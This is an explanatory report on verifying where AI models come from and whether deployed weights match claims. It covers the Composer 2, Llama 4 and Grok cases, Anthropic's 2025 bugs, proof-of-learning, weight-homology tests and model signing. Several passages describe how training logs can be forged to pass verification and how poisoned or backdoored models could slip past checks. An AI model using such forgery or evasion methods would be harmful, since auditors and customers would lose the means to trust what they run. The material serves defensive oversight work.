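A developer can mislead customers without saying anything false, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. The launch materials presented Composer 2 as a new Cursor model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, published on a developer's personal page, quotes the company crediting its "first continued pretraining run". A specialist would infer from "continued" that Composer 2 started from an earlier model, but not that the model was Kimi K2.5.

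VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer posting as Fynn intercepted Composer 2's requests and found a model identifier containing the string "kimi-k2p5-rl", which suggested that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor had blocked such interception in the previous version and soon blocked it again, so customers learned what the model was built on through an oversight. The identifier was weaker evidence than it looked, because whoever typed it could have typed something else. It persuaded people because nobody at Cursor had an obvious reason to invent it, and Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection within hours.

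Cursor's confirmation included a new claim that outsiders could not check. Robinson estimated that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot used on the base. The estimate may be correct, but the only evidence for it was the word of a company that had just admitted an omission. The omission could also have had contractual consequences. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user on Cursor's forum quoted a clause in Kimi's licence that requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Moonshot replied that Cursor's use was authorised. The successor, Composer 2.5, has the same base, according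 to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

In April 2025 Meta used one name for two sets of weights. It released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the model tested there was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a variant that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, so a careful reader could have noticed, but most people thought the score was for the model they could download.

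Users who ran the downloaded model noticed that it wrote differently from the version on LMArena's site, which favoured long answers full of emojis. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's matchups, said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and added the released version to its rankings, where it came in around 32nd. This is the clearest exposure of the four cases. Because the weights were open, LMArena could run the same contest with the released model and did not need an admission from Meta. If the model had been closed, nobody outside the company could have obtained the second set of weights.

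For Grok, the gap between the developer's description and the deployed system was in the system prompt. xAI had already promoted the chatbot as a seeker of truth when, according to the company, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May 2025. The weights may not have changed, in which case a hash of them would have matched throughout the incident.

The first evidence was Grok's replies about "white genocide", which were so far off topic that users noticed within hours. When some users asked Grok why it was doing this, it answered that its creators had instructed it to. That was roughly right, which is not very surprising because a model can repeat or paraphrase its system prompt. But Grok could also have made the answer up, and it could not have determined whether the person who wrote the instruction had permission. A subtler change, such as a slight preference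 for one company's drugs in a medical assistant, might have gone unnoticed for months. xAI responded by promising round-the-clock monitoring and publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Readers can now see what xAI says the prompt is and when it changes, but they still have to trust xAI that the server uses that text.

In Anthropic's case, the people who made the statements were mistaken too. The company had promised customers equivalent quality whichever of three kinds of chip handled a request. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that in August and September of that year, the routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company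 balanced traffic greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again with the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

The share was much lower for the same model on other companies' services. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's, about a ninetieth of the overall peak, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anyone reporting on "Sonnet 4" in those weeks therefore needed to specify which company's service they meant.

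A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third shows how far from the weights a fault can lie. To save time, the server used an approximate method to find the most probable next words, and for some combinations of settings a compiler bug made it drop the most probable word. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this bug. They removed the workaround in August, believing that they had fixed the cause. The symptoms then depended on which operations ran before and after, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

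User complaints exposed the problem. Anthropic's own evaluations missed it, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that would have helped, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison (2025). *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on Anthropic's status page on 9 September, described two bugs as resolved and said one had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem eight days later described three bugs and gave the peak share of requests affected, and Anthropic did not finish deploying the routing fix until around 18 September. The company seems to have been learning about the bugs as it went rather than hiding them, but a customer who relied on the first notice would have misunderstood the problem.

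The postmortem is unusually frank, and Anthropic committed to running quality tests continuously on its production systems. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, was unimpressed, noting that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its output and did not check it automatically. The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 partly support his concern. Anthropic found that one bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and that two unrelated internal experiments had made it hard to reproduce. The company also decided that more of its staff should use the exact public build. Many had been using a different version from the one customers had, so their experience was a poor guide to the public version.

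### How far to rely on developers' statements

Despite these problems, developer statements are useful because they contain much that only the developer knows. No outsider watched Anthropic train Mythos 5.2 or can count the training runs it abandoned. A developer's account of these subjects may be wrong, but it is better than none, and outsiders can use it as a list of things to test. This argument is much stronger for a model's history than for its present state. In August 2025, Anthropic did not know that its service was dropping the most probable word, and its users had better evidence of the problem even though they knew nothing about compilers.

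A developer may know where its model came from and not report it, as Cursor did with Composer 2. In such cases, an overseer needs a record made at the time that the developer can't quietly rewrite once the answer becomes embarrassing.

A second argument is that public claims carry a cost if they turn out to be false. Customers can sue or leave, journalists can compare what a company said in March with what it admits in May, and some false statements bring legal penalties. Suppose a company gains G from a misleading statement and loses L if someone exposes it, which happens with probability p. The threat deters a company that cares only about money when

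pL > G.

A large L has little effect if p is close to zero, and in Cursor's case p depended on whether an engineer remembered to block a kind of interception. The argument also assumes that the developer's claim is definite enough to be false. "A new model from Cursor" was too vague for that, and Meta could later point to its mention of an experimental version. A hospital that wants to hold its provider to a claim should therefore ask for a definite one in the contract, such as a commitment to serve one identified checkpoint with one identified system prompt and to give notice before changing either.

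Developers also argue that security requires some secrecy. The argument is sound for weights, which thieves could copy and strip of safeguards, and for the exact workings of filters, which attackers could learn to avoid. Naming an open base model also carries a small security risk, since an attacker can practise on the public weights and then try the same attacks on the product. But this risk would rarely justify hiding the base model from customers who need to know what they are buying. Cursor did not cite it as a reason for omitting its base model, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

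Security can justify withholding details from the public, but developers can still share them with outside evaluators. OpenAI let SecureBio test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked biological safeguards and would have been reckless to release, and METR has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material withheld from the public version. A developer can also identify a model's weights without revealing them, by publishing a commitment to a checkpoint on the day it publishes the system card. This would stop the developer from later claiming that the card described a different model, though it would not make the card true.

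## Records of training data and of parent models

In April the hospital's provider fine-tuned its assistant on clinical material. A commitment to the resulting weights would identify them, but not the clinical material the provider used or the model it started from. The hospital needs a lineage record to establish those or, if nobody kept one, some way to infer the lineage from the model itself.

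### What a lineage record contains

A complete record lists the source of each part of the data, when the developer collected it and under what licence. It includes a hash of the finished dataset and the filtering steps, preferably as code with document counts before and after, since a phrase like "we removed low-quality text" could describe almost any filter. For the training run, it includes the code, the settings, the random seed, the order of the examples and hashes of the intermediate checkpoints. If the developer started from an existing model, the record identifies that parent by the hash of a checkpoint as well as by name. The public summaries of training data that EU law requires are much less detailed.

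Suppose someone discovers in July that 300 documents in a popular clinical dataset give wrong doses. With a detailed record, the provider could quickly find out whether its April fine-tuning used the faulty version, and so could anyone who had built on the same checkpoint.

A hashed record can still be false, and much of the documentation that developers rely on is wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 1,858 datasets in 44 collections that developers use for fine-tuning. Experts chose widely used collections, and annotators traced each dataset's sources and licence. On popular hosting sites, the audit found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A licence can be lost or changed whenever someone repackages a dataset.

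A developer can unknowingly copy a wrong licence into its own record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes cryptographic proofs of fine-tuning, argues that "verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data". The audit was also limited to datasets that outsiders can open. Nobody has done a similar audit of the private collections behind the largest commercial models.

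### Proof-of-learning and its refutations

Even if the record describes a dataset perfectly, the developer may have trained the model on something else. An auditor could repeat the whole training run and compare the weights, but that would take as much computation as the original run. The weights would not match exactly either, because chips round and order their arithmetic slightly differently from run to run.

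Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of the run. Their main concern was theft: they wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it. Training changes the weights W in small steps,

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇L,

where L is the model's average error on a small batch of examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and logs which examples it used, signatures of those examples, and the settings. To check a segment, a verifier loads one logged checkpoint, repeats the k steps with the logged examples and obtains W′. The segment passes if W′ lies within a tolerance δ of the next logged checkpoint.

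To save computation, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the assumption that a forged log would contain suspicious jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a plausible history backwards from the final weights takes at least as much work as training forwards, in which case a thief would gain nothing by forging a log.

Within months, Zhang and colleagues described a way round this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). A thief who holds the final weights invents a sequence of checkpoints leading up to them, each much closer to the next than δ. The thief then alters the training examples slightly so that they produce almost no update. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move, so the result falls within the tolerance.

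Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, agreed that proof-of-learning can be forged but found that the earlier attack depended on weak settings. It had worked with segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%, which the verifier should choose, and it failed when they cut both by a factor of ten. They then built attacks that work across settings and need a fraction of the computation. One weakness was that the verifier saves work by checking only the largest updates, so a forger can steer it towards updates of their choice. Proving the scheme robust would also require knowing whether a given set of final weights could have come from only one training path, which is an open problem in learning theory.

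A false list of training data matters more to the hospital than a thief's savings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes forged logs in which a trainer swaps some examples for others while keeping the updates almost identical. Such a log could correspond to a real training run and still misstate which data the model learned from. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), researchers had yet to make proof-of-learning robust to cheating or efficient enough for large models.

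### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set out to verify the data itself in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their trainer gives the verifier the dataset, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. Before training, the trainer must also compute the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the trainer later replaces one document in the claimed dataset, the seed changes and so does the order of everything else, which then no longer fits the checkpoints. The trainer also can't pick a convenient starting point, or design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the order depends on the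 finished dataset.

The verifier then works in three stages:

1. Recompute the seed from the data and confirm the starting weights and the order.
2. Take about 1% of the examples in each segment and measure how well each checkpoint has memorised them, by subtracting the model's error on the example from its average error on held-out text. Models do unusually well on text they have just seen, and the effect then fades, so memorisation should peak at the checkpoint right after the example's turn.
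3. Retrain a few segments, picked at random or because the weights moved oddly, and compare the results.

The first two stages add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and the retraining adds more. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and divided its training into 18 segments.

This procedure is good at catching omissions. If the trainer claims documents that it never used, the model will have memorised them no more than held-out text. If 10% of held-out documents and 5% of claimed documents fall below some low level of memorisation, the trainer can have skipped at most half of the claimed documents, because skipping more would have pushed the share of claimed documents below that level above 5%. Choi and colleagues tried omitting 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment, and the measure distinguished even the 5% case from honest training.

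Undeclared additions are harder to find, since a verifier cannot measure memorisation of an undisclosed document. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code, the memorisation test did not detect the additions. However, the weights had moved further than usual, and retraining the segment exposed the difference. Additions spread over the whole run are also easy to catch, because retraining any segment would reveal them. But if the trainer tampers with only one of the 18 segments, too lightly to cause an unusual jump in the weights, a verifier who retrains two at random has a 2/18, or 11%, chance of picking that segment.

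Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect modest additions of data in a few segments, so it can't rule out that the model was trained on a copyrighted book or has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training material, so nobody can hash the data in advance. This is a large gap because current assistants owe much of their behaviour to reinforcement learning. The verifier also needs access to the developer's data and weights, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

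### Cheaper replay and zero-knowledge proofs

The most practical advance since then deals with additions to the training data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed, append-only log of every training update. Each entry holds a hash of the data batch and a compact summary of the weights before and after the update. A program running alongside the training replays a random 1% of updates and adds the results to the log. An outsider can then check the log with little computation, and can query whether particular text, such as benchmark questions, was used in training.

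On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method almost always detected added, omitted and swapped data in the amounts that matter for poisoning. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect additions. Recording the log lengthened training by at most 19%.

These tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which favours random replay. If replay were the only check, k dishonest updates would all escape with probability

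0.99ᵏ,

which is 37% for 100 updates and about 1% for 460. A trainer who put all the undeclared data into one update would escape 99% of the time. One update may be too little to leave a lasting behaviour, but this case deserves a test of its own. Liu and Sharma themselves cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow.

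The bigger weakness is that the signing program runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the log. Researchers have broken many obfuscation schemes, so a determined developer might break this one too. Liu and Sharma designed the method to guard against careless or mildly dishonest academic teams, and it does that much more convincingly than it guards against a company with a lot of money at stake.

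A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust such a program. This kind of proof is a calculation that convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Ideally, a developer would prove that running a certain training program on the dataset matching one commitment produced the weights matching another. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves this. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data or weights and receive proofs with the answers.

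The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. According to Liu and Sharma, one such system takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving 18,000 updates of a 10-billion-parameter model would take about 200 days, and frontier models are larger still. According to *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to check training with less computation, current proof systems are too computationally demanding for routine use on large models.

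Researchers have therefore tried to prove less than the whole training process. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a response to a model and to a dataset that a designated authority has authenticated, so a hospital might one day confirm that a medical regulator had approved the fine-tuning data. Part of the proof covers the difference in weights between the base model and the fine-tuned one, which is a smaller task than proving every step of the fine-tuning.

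In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint and then proves how well it predicts a set of texts. The proof skips the training steps, so the work required no longer depends on the length of training. For the operations the paper covered, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and checking the proof took under half a second. Despite the phrase "proof of training" in the title, the developer proves a property of the finished checkpoint. A developer who had stolen the weights, or trained them on undeclared data, could produce the same proof.

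Nobody outside a frontier laboratory can yet verify a complete training run. But a developer can hash the data, their order and the checkpoints now, with little compute, and an auditor with better tools can use these records in a few years. The developer also needs to keep the checkpoints themselves, because no later method can recover them once they are deleted.

### Testing for a parent without a record

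Customers learned which model Composer 2 was built on because Cursor forgot to block an interception. When a developer is more careful, outsiders have to identify the parent model by examining the deployed model itself, preferably its weights.

A model's weights start as random numbers, and some trace of them survives training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this trace to test whether two models started from independent random weights. They measure how similar the two models are, then make many artificial copies that would have been just as likely as the originals if the models were independent. One way to make such copies is to shuffle a network's internal units, which changes the position of its weights but not what it computes. If the real pair is more similar than all of 999 shuffled pairs, the p-value is 1/1000. This is the probability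 of so strong a match if the models were independent, whatever data the developers used.

Those tests assume an ordinary architecture and training procedure, and someone hiding a copy could defeat them by rearranging the weights. To handle such cases, Zhu and colleagues match the units of the two models by their activity, which also works when the architectures differ.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, derive a p-value from a formula instead of simulated copies. They compare embeddings, the lists of n numbers with which a model represents each word fragment. They find the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's and measure how closely it resembles a simple reordering of the n positions. Call this fit c, which can be at most n. If the models are unrelated, the rotation is random, and roughly

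p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2),

where n! allows for having searched every possible reordering.

One experiment replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with n = 896, with new ones trained from scratch on a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test found no evidence of copying. After 12 billion, c was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The rest of the original network had brought the new embeddings back into alignment with the old ones. Adding random noise does not hide a copy either. Noise as large as the weights reduced the model almost to guessing on a multiple-choice test, while c stayed at 99.8% of its maximum.

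Such a small number rules out coincidence, but it does not rule out a shared ancestor or show which of the two models came first. Zhang and Goldstein also trained models from different random seeds on the same data and found no significant match. A weight test would therefore miss distillation, which Anthropic accused Moonshot of.

If the suspect model is available only through an API, the evidence has to come from its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare how closely the suspect's outputs resemble those of a candidate parent and those of unrelated models. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, their test identified 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of its positive results were correct.

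That second figure depends on how many suspects are derived. If a test catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 94% of its positive results are right when half of the suspects are derived, but only 26% are right when one in fifty is. An auditor who screens hundreds of models should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to ask for the weights. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters. Zhang and Goldstein also point out that unrelated models now give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

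Palimpsestic membership inference avoids the problem of look-alike models. It is named after the palimpsest, a manuscript on which older writing shows through the new, and it relies on the fact that a language model retains text from late in its training better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues test whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the parent's training examples the later they came in the parent's training. If the parent's developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model's probabilities should not follow that order, even if it was trained on the same web pages. The test can also work on text the suspect has produced, without querying the model. A few hundred tokens of this text can be enough if the investigator repeats the last phase of the parent's training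 on reshuffled data. Otherwise, several hundred thousand are needed.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Access | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The two models started from independent random weights | Weights of both | Found every related pair among 210 pairs |
| Zhang and Goldstein | The rotation between the two sets of embeddings is random | Weights of both | No errors on a public benchmark |
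| Nikolić and colleagues | The suspect resembles the candidate parent no more than it resembles unrelated models | Outputs of both | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect is independent of the parent's shuffled data order | Queries to the suspect, and the parent's data order | p of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |

The palimpsest test requires the order of the parent's training data, so it works only if the parent's developer kept a good lineage record. A positive result would only partly reassure the hospital. It would connect the June assistant to the March model, but any fine-tuned version of the March model, including an unsafe one, is also its descendant.

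### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The alleged method was upcycling, in which a developer copies the weights of an ordinary model into a larger "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parts for each word.

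In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared models using four kinds of weight matrix from attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another. They computed the standard deviation of each matrix's weights in every layer and correlated the resulting curves between models. The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, while most pairs among twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a documented common origin, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from an existing model, also had closely matching curves.

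Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

The correlation is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number per layer. These numbers tend to change gradually with depth, and two unrelated curves that both rise towards the end will correlate strongly. Yoon and colleagues had no estimate of how often this happens, and their own results include correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models. They also give the length of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, which doesn't affect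 the correlation but suggests haste.

Later studies of the same measure had mixed results. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, it classified 99.6% of cases correctly, though they note that the benchmark lacks some kinds of pair, such as those involving a small model that a developer has enlarged. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found that the measure gives high scores to models with a common base, as HonestAGI had claimed. But the measure's scores for independently trained models overlapped substantially with those for models of different sizes from the same series. A high score would therefore be expected if Huawei had upcycled Qwen, but it is not enough to show that Huawei did so.

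The other evidence is also ambiguous. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, reports that Huawei's released code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is common and often legal, but a team can borrow the code that runs a model and still train its own weights. Huawei acknowledged the reuse and, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, said the lab had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions a former employee who said that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen. An insider could know this better than any statistician, but outsiders could not easily check the claim.

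HonestAGI went well beyond its evidence when it accused Huawei's staff of knowingly committing misconduct and fabricating what they reported. Huawei's denial contained nothing that outsiders could test. Zhang and Goldstein's February 2026 revision still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models of "unclear origin".

This dispute should be easier to settle than most, because both sets of weights are public and anyone can run a test on them with a proper null hypothesis. Huawei could also show an auditor its earliest checkpoints, the data order and the random seed. The auditor would recompute the starting weights from the seed, repeat the first segment of training and check whether the result matched the next checkpoint. This would require either some of Huawei's own Ascend chips or a tolerance wide enough to allow for differences between chips.

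## Hashing and signing the weights

Huawei and Alibaba both published their weights, so people on either side of the Pangu dispute can compare hashes to confirm that they are examining the same files. But matching hashes don't show where the files came from. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a saved hash shows whether the bytes have changed since it was saved, not whether they were ever the right bytes. A developer has to sign the hashes to connect the files to that developer.

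### From files to a signed manifest

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for this, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works. Suppose a developer releases a model as four large weight files, a settings file and a tokenizer file, which determines how the model splits text into tokens. Signing and checking it takes six steps:

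1. The signing program computes the SHA-256 hash of every file.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a named person, company or program.
5. If the developer uses Sigstore, an open-source signing system, the program also records the signing in a public transparency log and attaches proof of the entry.
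6. The recipient checks the signature, the certificate and the log proof, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares each result with the manifest.

The first five steps produce one small file that is stored beside the model, so the developer doesn't have to alter the weight files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the process on one of IBM's Granite models. Verification succeeds at first, then fails after the user deletes the settings file, even though the weights haven't changed.

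Signing the whole list is safer than signing each file, because separate signatures would let someone combine validly signed files from two different releases. The list also covers the text templates stored with the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack through such files and acknowledges that signing and checking the entire bundle would prevent it, but adds that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this. Separate hashes within the list are still useful. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, notes that programs can compute them in parallel and that a user who needs only some of the files can check only those.

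### A Merkle tree over four weight files

OMS signs a plain list of hashes. An audit report is easier to write if it can identify the whole model by one value, and CoSAI suggests computing such a root hash. A common way to do so is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Call the four weight files F₁ to F₄, let H be SHA-256 and let ∘ join values end to end. Then

h₁ = H(F₁), h₂ = H(F₂), h₃ = H(F₃), h₄ = H(F₄),

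h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∘ h₄),

R = H(h₁₂ ∘ h₃₄).

```
            R
          /   \
       h12     h34
       / \     / \
     h1   h2 h3   h4
```

Suppose a user has the root R from a trusted source and has downloaded only F₃. To show that F₃ belongs to the model, the publisher sends an inclusion proof, here h₄ and h₁₂. The user hashes F₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks whether the result equals R. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file pass. The proof stays short as the tree grows, because each extra level doubles the number of files but adds only one hash to the proof. With a million files, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

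If one bit in F₃ is flipped, the new h₃ will look nothing like the old one. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by a single bit in the usual encoding, but their SHA-256 hashes begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03. The change carries up to h₃₄ and R, while h₁, h₂, h₄ and h₁₂ stay the same, so anyone with both sets of hashes can find the altered file.

Ordinary compression changes every file of weights, and therefore every hash in the tree. A four-bit format might replace the weight 0.7312 with the code 7 and a scale of 0.1, which the server multiplies to get 0.7. After the developer has done this to every weight, all four files are about a quarter of their former size.

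Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, is also a Merkle tree, with log entries as its leaves. Rekor periodically signs the root together with the time. The proof in step 5 is an inclusion proof for the developer's entry.

### Tying a signature to an identity

Anyone can create a key pair, so a signature proves little unless the recipient knows whose key made it. Developers have traditionally kept the same private key for years, which gives thieves a long time to steal it. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the signer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, while the signing program creates a new key pair in memory. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and is valid for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in the Rekor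 log and discards the private key. Years later, a recipient can use the log's timestamp to confirm that the manifest was signed while the certificate was valid.

An automated training job can have its own identity, so no employee needs to log in. Whether an employee or a job signs the model, the recipient must specify which identity to expect. Otherwise, a signature from a stranger's account would pass, because it is cryptographically valid. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, has users enter both the identity and the login provider when they check a model signed through Sigstore.

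The log is mainly useful for detecting unauthorized releases signed with a valid identity. Suppose an employee uses the company's signing identity to publish a model with a backdoor. Recipients who require an inclusion proof will reject the model unless the employee records the signing in the public log. The company's security team checks the log entries under its identity against its planned releases, finds the unauthorized one, and warns users. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives this kind of rogue release as a reason for keeping the log.

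The log does not block the release, and anyone who downloads the model before the warning will see a successful verification. Someone also has to monitor the logs. Fulcio doesn't monitor the certificates it issues, and according to Sigstore's documentation, misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might go undetected without third-party monitoring. The software can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes one, fixed by Sigstore's maintainers in November 2026, that let an attacker with a single stolen login token produce valid signatures indefinitely.

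OMS also lets developers sign with an ordinary certificate or a bare key, neither of which requires a public log entry. Two models can therefore both have valid OMS signatures even if only one of the developers could spot a forged release in a log.

### Bills of materials

A manifest lists a model's files but not what went into them. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) lists the model's components, including its base model, training datasets and software dependencies. ralphbean's post *OMS model signature and other attestations*, in the signing project's public tracker, distinguishes the AI-BOM from the model signature and from build provenance, which describes how the model was built. Developers can put all three in the same kind of signed envelope.

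Two common formats for these lists are CycloneDX and SPDX, an ISO standard. Sigstore's tool Cosign works with both. Software can read the lists, so an operator can use them to enforce rules. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a server cluster that rejected a model with a valid signature because its CycloneDX list showed an unacceptable licence.

An accurate list for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5. But if Cursor had signed a list without it, the signature would have been just as valid. Honest developers may also leave models out, because dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, according to earlier work cited in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*.

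CoSAI answers that users can stop trusting a developer who signs a false claim. That depends on someone discovering the falsehood. If someone does, a signed list that leaves the base model blank would be much harder to explain away than a vague launch announcement.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA was the first large adopter. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of the examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate from its own site. An attacker who controlled that site could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and only users who had obtained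 the certificate earlier or from elsewhere would notice.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore under a company email address, though it still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's model hub, where the hub automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity. Automatic signing is convenient, but the signature shows only which account uploaded the files. As CoSAI notes, an insider could tamper with a model after training but before publication, so developers should sign it as early as they can. Google recommends signing during training and checking the signature before every use, but acknowledges that this assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

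Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. Its guide *Signing commits with GPG* explains how to use GPG, an older signing tool, to sign changes to a repository. These signatures help stop one user from impersonating another.

Checking model weights lags behind signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers. In the usual setup, a server downloads the model at startup from an address whose contents can change, and nothing compares the files with an expected hash. The paper proposes digest pinning, in which the operator writes the expected hash into the deployment settings and the server does not start if the files don't match it. Hashing the files in a separate pass after the download added up to 53% to delivery time, but hashing them during the download added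 less than 0.1%, so the extra time is no reason to skip the check.

Even a pinned server checks the files only once. Another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards, and if the model server restarts by itself, it can load the stored files again without a new check. A provider with full control of the machine could also skip the check. Evidence of what a server loaded has to come from another source, such as its processor.

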